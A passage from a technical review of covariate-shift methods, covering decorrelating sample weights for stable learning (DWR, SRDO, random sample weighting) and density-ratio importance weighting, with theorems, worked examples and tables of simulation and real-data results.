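*A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that this works under ideal conditions. It defines the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set of inputs that gives the same average outcome as all the inputs. Exactly one such set exists if every combination of input values has positive density in training. With unlimited data and weights that make the inputs independent with mean zero, every input outside the set gets a coefficient of exactly zero.

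The reason is simple. Let $E_w$ be an average over the weighted data and let $f(S)$ be the true average outcome. The weights depend only on the inputs, so they leave P(Y|X) unchanged. Because the inputs are independent, the slope of $V$ is

$$b_V = \frac{E_w[VY]}{E_w[V^2]} = \frac{E_w[V f(S)]}{E_w[V^2]} = \frac{E_w[V]\,E_w[f(S)]}{E_w[V^2]} = 0.$$

This holds however nonlinear $f$ is. The result for relevant inputs is weaker, guaranteeing only that each one has a nonzero coefficient under some suitable weighting. If $Y = S^2$ and the weighted distribution of $S$ is symmetric around zero, the slope of $S$ is zero, and the method discards the only relevant input. The same happens to both inputs when the outcome is their product. Xu and colleagues call such failures very rare, but U-shaped effects and interactions are common reasons for a linear model to be wrong.

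**Decorrelated weighting regression (DWR)**, the method of Kuang and colleagues, aims only for zero correlation:

1. Start with equal weights and all coefficients at zero.
2. Compute the weighted covariance of every pair of inputs.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce these covariances and the weighted prediction error, while limiting how much the weights vary.
4. Adjust the coefficients to reduce the weighted prediction error, and repeat from step 2 until the result settles.

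Uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. In the example above, $V$ closely tracks $S^2$, but $S$ and $V$ are uncorrelated from the start, so they already satisfy the covariance condition. Kuang and colleagues suggest adding powers of the inputs to the condition. Another problem is that the algorithm learns the weights and coefficients through one objective, so it can reduce its error by giving less weight to examples that the model predicts badly. The weights then depend on the outcomes, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Xu and colleagues analyse a version that first learns the weights from the inputs.

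**The sample reweighted decorrelation operator (SRDO)**, from Shen and colleagues, aims for full independence:

1. Build an artificial dataset by drawing each input separately, at random, from its own column of the training data. This keeps the distribution of each input but breaks the links between them.
2. Train a classifier to tell artificial rows from real ones.
3. Give each real example a weight equal to its estimated probability of being artificial divided by its estimated probability of being real, and rescale the weights to average 1.
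4. Fit the linear model with these weights.

In the example, exact weights of this kind would reduce the slope of $V$ from 1.13 to zero, and the error would be 2 regardless of the correlation between $V$ and $S^2$.

*Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* (Kuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a related method that selects training examples instead of weighting them. The method converts all inputs to yes-or-no values and looks for examples that match a fractional factorial design, a type of plan that statisticians use for experiments. The design has 128 rows, and for any four inputs, all 16 combinations of values appear equally often. If the training data contain every row, each input in the selected subset is uncorrelated with every product of up to three others. In a simulation where the model omitted the product of two inputs, balancing the inputs in pairs left the unstable feature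 correlated with that product, while selecting the subset removed the correlation. But the method discards at least 1,872 of the 2,000 training examples.

### The cost in effective sample size

Weighting has a similar cost, because a few examples with large weights come to dominate the fit. If the weights average 1, a common measure of how many equally weighted examples the data are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{average of } w^2}.$$

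According to Shen and colleagues, the coefficient error due to noise grows with $\sqrt{E[w^2]/n}$. Weighting therefore reduces approximation error but increases estimation error, and in a small sample the increase can outweigh the reduction.

The price rises steeply with correlation. For two normal inputs with correlation $\rho$, the exact weights that make them independent have an average square of

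$$E[w^2] = \frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{1-4\rho^2}} \quad\text{for } |\rho| < \tfrac12,$$

and an infinite one for stronger correlations. At $\rho = 0.4$ the average square is only 1.4. But with five separate pairs the factors multiply to about 5.4, so 1,000 examples are worth about 186. Estimated weights are always finite, but when the correlations are strong they either vary a great deal or leave some of the dependence in place.

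Much of this extra variance is unnecessary. Removing the correlation between relevant and unstable inputs protects the model, but these methods also remove correlations among the relevant inputs. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) combines weighting with a limit on the number of inputs to offset the added variance. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler remedy, which is to run a weighting method ten times from different random starting values, average the ten weights of each example, and fit the model once with the averages.

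This works because many sets of weights satisfy the same conditions. Yu and colleagues prove this for a version of DWR that requires the weighted means and covariances to be exactly zero. If any solution exists, there are infinitely many once the number of examples $n$ exceeds $p(p+1)/2+1$, where $p$ is the number of inputs. For ten inputs, that threshold is 56 examples. The average of several solutions is also a solution, and it is usually smoother. If each of ten sets has an average squared weight of 5, and the average product of weights from two different sets is 2, the averaged weights have an average square of $(5+9\cdot2)/10 = 2.3$. This raises the effective size of a sample of 1,000 from 200 to about 435.

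### Random weights as artificial environments

He and colleagues don't try to make the inputs independent. Their method, random sample weighting (RSW), creates many different weightings and looks for a model that suits all of them:

1. Draw several random weighting functions that depend only on the inputs. Each one turns the training data into an artificial environment.
2. In each environment, compute the weighted error and its gradient, which is zero if the current coefficients are already the best ones there.
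3. Update the model to reduce the average error plus penalties on the size of the gradients and the number of inputs in use.
4. Draw new weights and repeat.

If some weightings weaken the link between $V$ and the omitted term, the best coefficient for $V$ changes between artificial environments, and the gradient penalty discourages reliance on $V$.

The supporting theorem says that the slope of $V$ varies more across the weightings than the slope of $S$. It assumes that the weights leave the averages of $S^2$, $V^2$ and $SV$ unchanged, and that $B = E_w[V g(S)]$ varies more than $A = E_w[S g(S)]$. With standardised inputs, the normal equations give

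$$\mathrm{Var}(b_V) - \mathrm{Var}(b_S) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(B)-\mathrm{Var}(A)}{1-r^2},$$

so the conclusion is equivalent to the second assumption. That assumption can fail. In the example with $Y = S+S^2$, $A$ is the weighted average of $S^3$, which changes whenever the weights favour one side of the curve. He and colleagues argue that unstable features usually do vary more, and that ordinary weighting functions work well in practice. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on its experiments.

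### What the simulations found

Kuang and colleagues generated five relevant and five unstable inputs. The outcome was a linear function of the relevant inputs plus the product of the first three, with noise of standard deviation 0.3. They fitted linear models without the product.

The simulations created each environment by keeping cases with probability $|r|^{-5D}$, where $r$ is a chosen bias rate, not a correlation, and $D$ is the distance between the true average outcome $f(S)$ and one unstable feature $V$. For negative $r$, $D$ is the distance between $f(S)$ and $-V$, which reverses the correlation between $V$ and $f(S)$. At $r = 1.7$, a case where $V$ and $f(S)$ differed by 1 was 7% as likely to be kept as one where they were equal. Because selection depended on $f(S)$ and $V$ but not on the noisy outcome, $P(Y|X)$ was the same in every environment.

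They trained on 2,000 cases with a positive bias rate and tested on rates from −3 to 3, excluding those between −1 and 1. The table gives the average root mean squared error, with its standard deviation across test environments in brackets:

| Training bias rate | Ordinary least squares | DWR |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.486 (0.058) | 0.476 (0.010) |
| 1.7 | 0.514 (0.090) | 0.473 (0.012) |
| 2.0 | 0.568 (0.144) | 0.476 (0.008) |

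Ordinary least squares became less stable as the misleading correlation in training grew stronger, while DWR barely changed. More data didn't make ordinary least squares more stable. At a bias rate of 1.7, its standard deviation across environments rose from 0.084 with 1,000 training cases to 0.090 with 2,000 and 0.104 with 4,000. Approximation error can explain this increase, but scarce data can't. Lasso and ridge regression, which penalise large coefficients, were slightly less stable than ordinary least squares.

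DWR's model was stable but still misspecified. Its error was 0.47 to 0.48, while a model that included the missing product could reach about 0.3, the error from noise alone. DWR also did worse than ordinary training when the test correlation was similar to the training one, as expected from the example with $S^2$. Its advantage shrank with 40 inputs, where its standard deviation was 0.073, compared with 0.138 for ordinary least squares.

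He and colleagues varied the omitted term. Their outcome was a linear function plus the output of a small neural network with random weights, and they increased the range of those weights, called the scale, from 6 to 8. They trained linear models on 1,000 cases from one environment and tested them in ten environments, one of which had the same bias rate as the training data. The table gives the mean squared error averaged over the ten environments, with its standard deviation in brackets. The last column shows results for one of two versions of RSW, which performed similarly.

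| Scale of the omitted term | Ordinary training | DWR | SRDO | RSW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.577 (0.442) | 0.517 (0.330) | 0.594 (0.459) | 0.423 (0.075) |
| 7 | 0.718 (0.599) | 0.685 (0.560) | 0.705 (0.585) | 0.385 (0.093) |
| 8 | 0.775 (0.639) | 0.636 (0.445) | 0.770 (0.631) | 0.534 (0.072) |

Ordinary training became less stable as the omitted term grew, but its average error rose too. The standard deviation was 77% of the average error at a scale of 6, 83% at 7 and 82% at 8, so relative instability rose and then levelled off. Because the selection rule depends on the true function, a larger omitted term changed the environments as well as the degree of misspecification.

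SRDO did about as well as ordinary training here, and DWR's gains were uneven. DWR lowered the standard deviation by 25% at a scale of 6, 7% at 7 and 30% at 8, and in a separate test with 20 inputs it raised it from 0.391 to 0.421. In the simulations of Kuang and colleagues with ten inputs, the reduction was more than 80%. (They measured root mean squared error, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.)

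The design of the inputs probably explains much of the difference. In the main simulations by Kuang and colleagues, the unstable features were independent of the relevant ones before selection. The simulations by He and colleagues generated each unstable feature from the relevant ones, which gave it a correlation of about 0.9 with one of them even before selection. Weights that remove such strong correlations are hard to estimate from 1,000 cases.

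RSW was far more stable than ordinary training in all these tests. EIIL, an existing method that divides the training data into artificial environments, was also stable. Its standard deviation was 0.084 at a scale of 6 and 0.059 at a scale of 8, where it was slightly more stable than RSW.

Yu and colleagues made the relevant inputs strongly correlated with one another, which is where weighting should cost most. Every pair of relevant inputs had a correlation of 0.9 before selection. The model again omitted a product of three inputs, and the training bias rate was 2.1. The table gives the average error, with its standard deviation across environments in brackets:

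| Training cases | Ordinary least squares | DWR | DWR, averaged weights | SRDO | SRDO, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.393 (0.057) | 0.600 (0.054) | 0.507 (0.039) | 0.405 (0.034) | 0.392 (0.036) |
| 2,000 | 0.388 (0.048) | 0.464 (0.038) | 0.407 (0.035) | 0.410 (0.028) | 0.407 (0.022) |
| 15,000 | 0.382 (0.045) | 0.391 (0.038) | 0.375 (0.026) | 0.428 (0.030) | 0.418 (0.030) |

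With 1,000 cases, DWR was about as unstable as ordinary least squares, and its average error was about 50% higher. Averaging the weights narrowed this gap, but even then DWR needed 15,000 cases to beat ordinary least squares on average error. SRDO was more stable than ordinary training at every sample size, but not more accurate on average. It did better when the misleading correlation was stronger and the unstable features were also correlated with one another. In that setting, with 2,000 cases and a bias rate of 2.5, SRDO cut the average error from 0.602 to 0.496 and the standard deviation from 0.217 to 0.049.

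The same problem appeared in a nonlinear model that was too small. Yu and colleagues generated outcomes with one neural network and fitted a lower-capacity network to 25,000 cases. As the training bias rate rose from 1.8 to 2.2, the average error with ordinary training rose from 0.188 to 0.498, and its standard deviation rose from 0.051 to 0.312. With SRDO and averaged weights, the average error rose only from 0.144 to 0.201.

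The simulation in Shen and colleagues is harder to interpret. When pairs of inputs had a correlation of 0.9 in training, SRDO lowered the average error from 1.476 to 1.225 and the standard deviation from 0.213 to 0.065. But the "misspecification" they added to the outcome was a linear function of the inputs. If that function had been the same in every environment, the linear model would have been correct, and ordinary least squares would have had an error close to 1, which is the error due to noise alone. The added function therefore seems to have differed between training and test data, which would make this a Y|X shift.

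### The missing control

None of these studies fitted a well-specified model to the same data. Yu and colleagues say that some misspecification "is needed", because otherwise the model would already find the relevant inputs, but they don't test this. Kuang and colleagues could have tested it by adding one input column containing the product that their linear models left out.

We can build such a control from the example with $Y = S+S^2$ by adding noise with standard deviation 0.3 and including $S^2$ as an input. With 1,000 training cases and a correlation of 0.8 between $V$ and $S^2$, Ge and colleagues' formula for correctly specified models gives an expected regret of about 0.001, even if the correlation reverses to −0.8 in the test data. Without $S^2$ as an input, the regret is 5.12.

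An experiment by Xu and colleagues is the closest thing to a control, and its result suggests that misspecification does not explain all such instability. They used 10,000 training cases with five relevant inputs and five irrelevant ones, two of which were correlated with the outcome because of selection. They ranked the inputs with ten methods, including DWR, SRDO, lasso and random forests, then trained a neural network on the top-ranked inputs and tested it in ten environments. DWR and SRDO were the best at finding the relevant inputs, although DWR failed when the outcome was a complicated nonlinear function and the misleading correlation was strong.

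Xu and colleagues also varied how many of SRDO's top-ranked inputs the neural network received, and it predicted best with five. Extra inputs made its predictions worse, even though the network can represent curves and interactions that a linear model can't. Scarce data is a likely reason. With a training bias rate of 2.5 and a stricter selection rule than that of Kuang and colleagues, a case where one unstable feature differed from the true average outcome by 0.5 was about 1% as likely to stay in the data as one where they were equal. The training data therefore contained few cases that could show which of the two mattered, a form of underspecification that a larger model class doesn't solve.

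### Tests on real data

On real data, these methods usually helped most when the test environment differed most from the training one, but the experiments can't isolate covariate shift. Kuang and colleagues trained models on one US state and used temperature, humidity, pressure and wind to predict levels of PM10, a type of particulate pollution, in ten states. DWR did worse than lasso in states with similar average weather and better in states with very different weather, and its error varied least overall. But the same weather may go with different pollution levels in different states because the sources of pollution differ. The researchers also chose the method's settings using data from four of the ten test states, which someone with data from only one state couldn't do.

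Shen and colleagues predicted house prices in King County, Washington, from 16 inputs. They trained on houses built between 1900 and 1919 and tested on six construction periods up to 2015. All methods became less accurate for newer houses. SRDO performed about as well as the others in the first two periods and clearly better in the last four. Using the same split, He and colleagues found that some methods did worse than ordinary training, while RSW had the clearest advantage in the worst period. Yu and colleagues found that averaging the weights improved existing methods in most periods.

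The house-price test of Shen and colleagues breaks the overlap condition, because year of construction is an input and no training house was built after 1919. Their advertising test breaks it too. They predicted whether users of the messaging app WeChat would like an advertisement, using 56 inputs that included age, but trained only on users in their twenties and tested on five age groups up to 60 and over. SRDO's gains in the advertising test were moderate. In both tests, any gain on inputs outside the training range depends on how well the linear model extrapolates.

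He et al. and Yu et al. each also trained models on census records of white women and tested whether the models could predict high incomes in nine other groups defined by race and sex. RSW did better than the other methods, and weight averaging helped most for the male groups. But the shift to those groups is more than a change in how common each kind of person is. If sex is an input, men lie outside the training data, and if it isn't, men and women with the same recorded inputs may have different chances of a high income.

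Two further tests by Kuang, Zhang and colleagues have similar limits. In the first, they predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, training on 21 patients and testing on three groups of 7. Their subsampling method had the lowest error in all three groups, but groups this small can differ by chance. In the second, a simulated classification task, they selected cases by whether the unstable feature matched the outcome itself. This selection makes the feature informative about the outcome even when the relevant inputs are known, which creates a Y|X shift.

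An image experiment by He and colleagues comes closer to a pure covariate shift. They divided handwritten digits into two classes and coloured them red or green, mostly according to class. They then changed 20% or 25% of the labels at random, independently of colour, so colour adds no information about the label once the digit is known. In the test data, the link between colour and class was largely reversed. They deliberately used a network too small to recognise the digits well, and with ordinary training it relied heavily on colour. RSW had lower accuracy on the training data but the highest accuracy on the test data. Similarly, dropping $V$ in the example with $S^2$ raises the error from 0.72 to 2 in the training environment but lowers it from 5.84 to 2 when the correlation reverses.

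## Experiments that reweight the training data

Weighting the training examples can make the training inputs resemble the test inputs without changing the examples. If misspecification causes the loss of accuracy under covariate shift, weighting should improve the model's predictions on the test distribution. If the model is correctly specified, weighting can only make its estimates noisier.

In the example of the two hypothetical hospitals, weighting Hospital A's patients by their density ratios, 4 for complex patients and 0.25 for routine ones, moves the best single readmission rate from 18% to Hospital B's 42%. With 1,000 patients from A, the expected regret at B falls from about 0.058 to about 0.001. Weighting doesn't change a model with a separate rate for each type of patient, because all patients of the same type have the same weight.

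### The weighting identity

Let $g(x,y)$ be any quantity that depends on an input and its outcome, such as a model's squared error. Its average over the test distribution is

$$E_Q[g] = \iint g(x,y)\,q(x)\,P(y|x)\,dy\,dx = \iint \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,g(x,y)\,p(x)\,P(y|x)\,dy\,dx = E_P[w(X)\,g(X,Y)].$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $p(x)$, so it requires overlap. It also uses the same $P(y|x)$ for both distributions, so weights based on inputs alone can't correct a Y|X shift. They correct only the mismatch between training and test inputs, and they can't remove noise.

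### Shimodaira's theorem and example

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that in large samples the density ratio is the best weight for a misspecified model. By the identity above, the fit weighted this way converges to the model with the lowest test loss in its class, while fits with other weights generally converge to a different model. If the model is correct, every reasonable weighting converges to the truth, and equal weights are best because they give the least variable estimates. At moderate sample sizes, the best choice lies between equal weights and the density ratio.

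In a numerical example, Shimodaira fits a straight line to 100 observations of the curve $y=-x+x^3$ with noise of standard deviation 0.3. Training inputs are normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and test inputs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. With unlimited training data, ordinary least squares gives $y=0.5x-0.25$, whose slope has the opposite sign from that of the best line for the test inputs, $y=-0.73x$.

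A control is easy to add by making the true relation a straight line and keeping the inputs and noise the same. The large-sample formulas then give these approximate values for the expected regret with 100 training examples:

| True relation | Ordinary least squares | Full density-ratio weights |
|---|---|---|
| The curve $-x+x^3$ | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| A straight line | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Weighting removes about 98% of the wrong model's regret and roughly doubles the correct model's.

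### Effective sample size and the weight exponent

The correct model loses accuracy because weighting reduces the effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$. When the weights are rescaled to average 1, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $n$ divided by the average squared weight. If 800 of Hospital A's 1,000 patients have a weight of 0.25 and the 200 complex patients have a weight of 4, the complex patients provide 80% of the total weight. The average squared weight is then 3.25, and the effective sample size is about 308.

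A compromise is to raise the density ratio to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. An exponent of 0 gives ordinary training, and an exponent of 1 gives full weighting. In Shimodaira's example, the exponent has these effects:

| Exponent | Fitted line with unlimited data | Regret with unlimited data | Effective size of 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.500x-0.250$ | 0.199 | 100 |
| 0.25 | $-0.279x-0.035$ | 0.020 | 80 |
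| 0.56 | $-0.588x-0.003$ | 0.002 | 58 |
| 1 | $-0.730x$ | 0 | 42 |

Most of the benefit comes early. An exponent of 0.25 removes 90% of the regret but only a fifth of the effective sample.

Zhang and colleagues derive the limit distribution for linear models when the density ratio is known. Let $h$ be the vector of model inputs, including the constant 1, let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance, and let $b_\lambda$ be the gap between the truth and the best model under the weights $w^\lambda$. The fitted coefficients $\hat\theta_\lambda$ converge to that model's coefficients $\theta_\lambda$, and

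$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_\lambda-\theta_\lambda)\ \to\ N\big(0,\ \Sigma_\lambda^{-1}V_\lambda\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}\big),$$

$$\Sigma_\lambda=E_P[w^\lambda hh^\top],\qquad V_\lambda=E_P\big[w^{2\lambda}(b_\lambda^2+\sigma^2)hh^\top\big].$$

The exponent $\lambda$ moves the target $\theta_\lambda$ if the model is misspecified, and it changes the variance through the squared weights $w^{2\lambda}$. If the model is a single constant, the noise part of the variance is exactly $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$.

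Shimodaira also proposed a criterion for choosing the weights from the data. A chapter by Kanamori and Shimodaira in the collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues gives it as

$$IC=-2\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{q(x_i)}{p(x_i)}\log p(y_i|x_i,\hat\theta_\lambda)+2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(KH^{-1}\big).$$

The first term measures how well the fitted model predicts the training outcomes, using full density-ratio weights regardless of the exponent used in fitting. The second term corrects for evaluating the model on its own training data. $H$ is the average curvature of the weighted loss, and $K$ measures how much its gradient varies. Divided by $2n$, the criterion estimates the expected test loss with an error that shrinks faster than $1/n$.

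On the chapter's sample of 100, the criterion selected an exponent of 0.56. The large-sample formulas give an expected regret of about 0.005 at that exponent and 0.004 at full weighting, so the choice between them makes little difference here.

In a second experiment in the chapter, Kanamori and Shimodaira varied how wrong the model was. They fitted quadratics to a quadratic curve plus a cubic term whose size they varied, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times with 100 examples each. They drew 30 of the inputs from the test distribution and chose the distribution of the other 70 to make the estimates more precise. The chosen exponent was close to 0 when the cubic term was small and approached 1 as that term grew. A larger error in the model thus needed stronger weighting, as the misspecification account predicts.

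### Estimated weights on real data

In practice the density ratio is unknown. In *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, Huang, Smola and colleagues estimate the weights without estimating either density. Their method, kernel mean matching, chooses weights so that the weighted averages of many features of the training inputs match the averages of the same features in the test inputs. In 100 repetitions of Shimodaira's example, these weights gave a lower test loss than the true density ratio or the weights chosen by the criterion. One likely reason is that they also correct chance imbalances in a particular sample.

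They then created shifts in real data. In one test, they took 699 breast cancer records with nine features and kept each record for training with probability 0.8 if a chosen feature was above 5, and 0.2 otherwise. Weighting lowered the classifier's error whichever feature they chose. It also improved on unweighted training in all 23 further experiments. But in some of those, selection depended on the outcome, which shifts the distribution of Y given X.

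The classifier in the cancer test used a Gaussian kernel, which generates a universal class, so the gains from reweighting can't come from approximation error that would remain with unlimited data. But Huang and colleagues used fairly wide kernels, which favour smooth functions, and with only a few hundred records such a model can behave like one that is too small. Gogolashvili and colleagues' simulation of a near-step function shows the same effect.

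Huang and colleagues also prove that, even with the correct weights, the matched averages can differ by an amount of order $\sqrt{C^2/n+1/m}$, where $C$ is the largest density ratio, $n$ is the number of training examples and $m$ is the number of test inputs. If $C$ rises from 1 to 10, the same precision requires 100 times as many training examples.

Despite these drawbacks, analysts have a reason to weight the data instead of using a larger model. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) argue in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that a very complex model also has a large variance. An analyst therefore needs a model of moderate size, which is usually somewhat misspecified.

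### Averaging over exponents

Zhang and colleagues avoid committing to a single exponent. Their method, published in August 2026, works as follows:

1. Estimate the density ratio from the training inputs and unlabelled test inputs.
2. Fit the linear model by weighted least squares at the exponents 0, 0.1, and so on up to 1.
3. Choose non-negative shares $a$ for the 11 fits, adding up to 1, by minimising the criterion below.
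4. Predict with the average of the fits, using those shares.

Let $\hat f_a$ be the averaged fit and $\hat f_1$ the fully weighted one. The criterion is

$$C(a)=\underbrace{\hat E_Q\big[(\hat f_a-\hat f_1)^2\big]}_{\text{distance from the fully weighted fit}}+\ \phi\,\underbrace{\hat E_Q\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat f_a,\hat f_1)\big]}_{\text{noise that both fits share}}.$$

The fully weighted fit serves as a proxy for the best model on the test distribution because it is nearly unbiased. But it is also noisy, so the second term penalises averages that include much of it, which would otherwise look accurate merely because they share its noise. With $\phi=2$, the criterion estimates the test error, apart from a constant.

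Zhang and colleagues prove that when the model is wrong, the ratio of the method's excess test error to that of the best possible average tends to 1. The theorem requires a bounded density ratio, a good enough estimate of it, and an approximation error that doesn't vanish too quickly. When the model is correct and the noise variance is constant, no fixed average has a lower expected error than ordinary least squares at any sample size. In that case, the chosen shares concentrate near exponent 0 if $\phi$ grows with the sample size, for example as $\log n$, but the proof doesn't cover $\phi=2$.

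The main simulation has six inputs. The true function contains two cubic terms and a product term that the linear model omits. Training inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Test inputs have standard deviation 1, and two of them have a mean of 1.2 or 1.5. Zhang and colleagues used 50 to 200 training examples, varied the noise, and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. Ordinary least squares did well when the sample was small and the noise was high. Stronger weighting became more competitive as the noise fell, and the averaging method with $\phi=\log n$ remained competitive throughout.

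The sizes of the errors explain this. At the larger shift, misspecification gives ordinary least squares a regret of about 0.86, regardless of sample size. With 50 examples, sampling error adds about 15 at the highest noise level but only about 1.1 at the lowest, according to the large-sample formula. Full weighting would remove the regret from misspecification, but it reduces the effective sample size from 50 to less than 5, and the model has seven coefficients.

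In a second simulation, the linear model was correct. The average share of ordinary least squares rose towards 1 as the training sample grew from 25 to 1,600, but it rose more slowly when the shift was larger.

Zhang and colleagues also predicted the birth weights of babies born in the United States in 2024 from linear models trained on births in 2016. The models used 20 characteristics of the mother, pregnancy and baby, such as the mother's age and the length of the pregnancy, which required 28 coefficients. For each of 1,000 random draws, the researchers measured how far each method's squared error was above that of the best method in that draw. The table gives the average gap, in hundredths of a squared kilogram:

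| Training births | Averaging, $\phi=\log n$ | Ordinary least squares | Full weighting | One exponent, Shimodaira's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.031 | 1.117 | 1.423 | 1.271 |
| 100 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.349 | 0.277 |
| 150 | 0.077 | 0.113 | 0.183 | 0.120 |
| 200 | 0.051 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.072 |

Averaging had the smallest gap at every sample size, and full weighting was always worse than none. Capping the largest weights hardly helped. The advantage of averaging over ordinary least squares suggests that the linear model is somewhat wrong or that the noise is uneven, since ordinary least squares should do better when the model is correct and the noise is constant. The differences between these two methods are small, though, at less than 0.001 squared kilograms. The relation between the inputs and birth weight may also have changed between 2016 and 2024, and none of the methods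 corrects for that.

### Weighting only the shifts that matter

Density-ratio weights depend on every input, including those that have no bearing on the outcome. If phone brand is an input and a hospital's patients switch brands, the weights become more variable without improving any prediction.

In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) train a network to compress the inputs into a shorter representation that keeps the information about the outcome. They then estimate the density ratio of the representation and use it to train a weighted predictor on the representation. This ratio is the average of the original input ratio over all inputs with the same representation. If the representation is sufficient, meaning that the discarded details add nothing about the outcome, this averaging leaves the expected test loss unchanged and makes the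 weights less variable.

Jiao and colleagues prove that, for a fixed sufficient representation and a fixed model class with finitely many parameters, weighting by the density ratio of the representation gives a lower expected test loss in large samples than weighting by the density ratio of the original inputs. The result requires accurate enough estimates of the density ratios, and the ratio for the original inputs must vary among inputs with the same representation. If the irrelevant inputs don't shift, the two weightings can perform equally well.

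One of their examples makes the gain exact. Training inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and only one affects a yes-or-no outcome. The density ratio is a product of factors $1+\tau_j(2x_j-1)$, so $\tau_j$ sets how strongly input $j$ shifts. The predictor assigns everyone the same probability, so it is misspecified. In large samples, weighting on all inputs multiplies the expected regret of representation weighting by

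$$\prod_{j\ \text{irrelevant}}\Big(1+\frac{\tau_j^2}{3}\Big).$$

With ten irrelevant inputs and $\tau_j=0.9$ for each, the factor is about 11. Suppose the relevant input shifts equally strongly and the outcome's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.95 across that input's range. With 1,000 training examples, the regret in log loss is about 0.0006 for representation weighting, 0.006 for weighting on all inputs and 0.037 without weights. Both kinds of weighting correct the misspecified model, but weighting on all inputs does so much less precisely because it includes the irrelevant shifts.

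Jiao and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated and four real datasets, averaging ten runs. All but the last column use a learned representation:

| Test accuracy (%) | Weights from the representation | Weights from all inputs | No weights | Weights from all inputs, no representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (simulated) | 97.0 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| Moon (simulated) | 91.1 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 71.7 |
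| Blood | 74.4 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 50.6 |
| Breast cancer | 92.2 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
| Haberman | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Office-Caltech photos | 68.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 37.0 |

Weights computed from the representation gave the highest accuracy each time. Weights computed from all inputs helped on three datasets, made no difference on two and hurt on one. The experiments raised the weights to powers between 0 and 1, whereas the theorems cover full weighting.

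Representation weighting had worse results when the photo network was pretrained on a large image collection. Ordinary training then reached 95.8%, 87.5% and 100% on three of the four photo sources, compared with 85.9%, 76.9% and 83.4% for representation weighting. Representation weighting did better only on the fourth, with 100% compared with 91.5%. The two procedures differ in more than the weights, and Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the photo sources may not satisfy covariate shift. Even when two populations have the same P(Y|X), their outcome rates can differ among cases with the same representation if the representation loses relevant information.

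### Networks that fit every training example

Byrd and Lipton, in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), found that weights affect deep networks early in training, but the effect fades as training continues. They mostly weighted one class of examples more heavily than another, so their experiments test the effect of weights in general rather than a correction for covariate shift. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore it.

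If a model fits every training outcome exactly, its weighted squared error on the training data is zero for any set of positive weights, so the weights do not favour one exact fit over another. For a linear model with more parameters than examples, gradient descent starting from zero reaches the same exact fit with or without weights.

Classifiers usually minimise a loss that never quite reaches zero, and there the effect fades slowly. Take one negative example at $x=-1$, one positive example at $x=1$, and the classifier $f(x)=ax+b$, which predicts "positive" when $f(x)>0$. Give the positive example a weight of 10. The exponential loss, which behaves like the usual logistic loss once both examples are well classified, is

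$$10\,e^{-(a+b)}+e^{-(a-b)}.$$

Gradient descent from zero with very small steps gives $a+b=\ln(1+20t)$ and $a-b=\ln(1+2t)$ after training time $t$. The boundary between the two predictions lies at $-b/a$:

| Training time | Boundary with a weight of 10 | Boundary without weights |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | −0.82 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.47 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.18 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.07 | 0 |

In the long run, the weight adds only a constant, $\ln 10\approx2.3$, to the difference between $a+b$ and $a-b$, while both keep growing. Ending training early or penalising large parameters stops this growth and so preserves part of the weight's effect.

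Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the fading to losses with exponential tails and propose losses that fall off as a power of $a+b$ or $a-b$ instead. In the example, a loss that falls off as the reciprocal keeps the boundary at about −0.37 however long training lasts. In their neural network experiments, the new loss improved accuracy by up to 9 percentage points over the usual weighted loss.

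Even when reweighting has a lasting effect, that effect isn't necessarily the right correction. Once a network fits all its training examples, its test errors come from how it predicts on inputs between them. This problem is closer to underspecification than to misspecification, and reweighting doesn't add examples where they are missing.

### What reweighting can and cannot establish

The controlled experiments support misspecification as a cause. Weighting helps when the model is wrong, the best exponent on the weights rises with the size of the model's error, and a correct model does best without weights. The results on real datasets are weaker evidence, because weighting can fail even when the model is wrong if the weights are too variable or badly estimated. An improvement from weighting doesn't prove misspecification either, since a flexible model with too little data can also benefit.

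Reweighting also serves only one known test distribution. In Shimodaira's example, the line fitted with full weights is the best one for the test inputs, but it does badly on the original training inputs:

| Raw error with unlimited data | Training inputs | Test inputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.465 | 0.293 | 0.172 |
| Full weighting | 0.976 | 0.094 | 0.882 |

Weighting cuts the test error by two-thirds but makes the gap between the two environments five times as large. It still fits a straight line, but to a different part of the curve, so an analyst who expects many unknown test distributions can't rely on it for stability. Shen, Kuang and their colleagues designed their decorrelating weights for that situation.

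## Natural shifts in datasets: how much of the loss comes from the inputs

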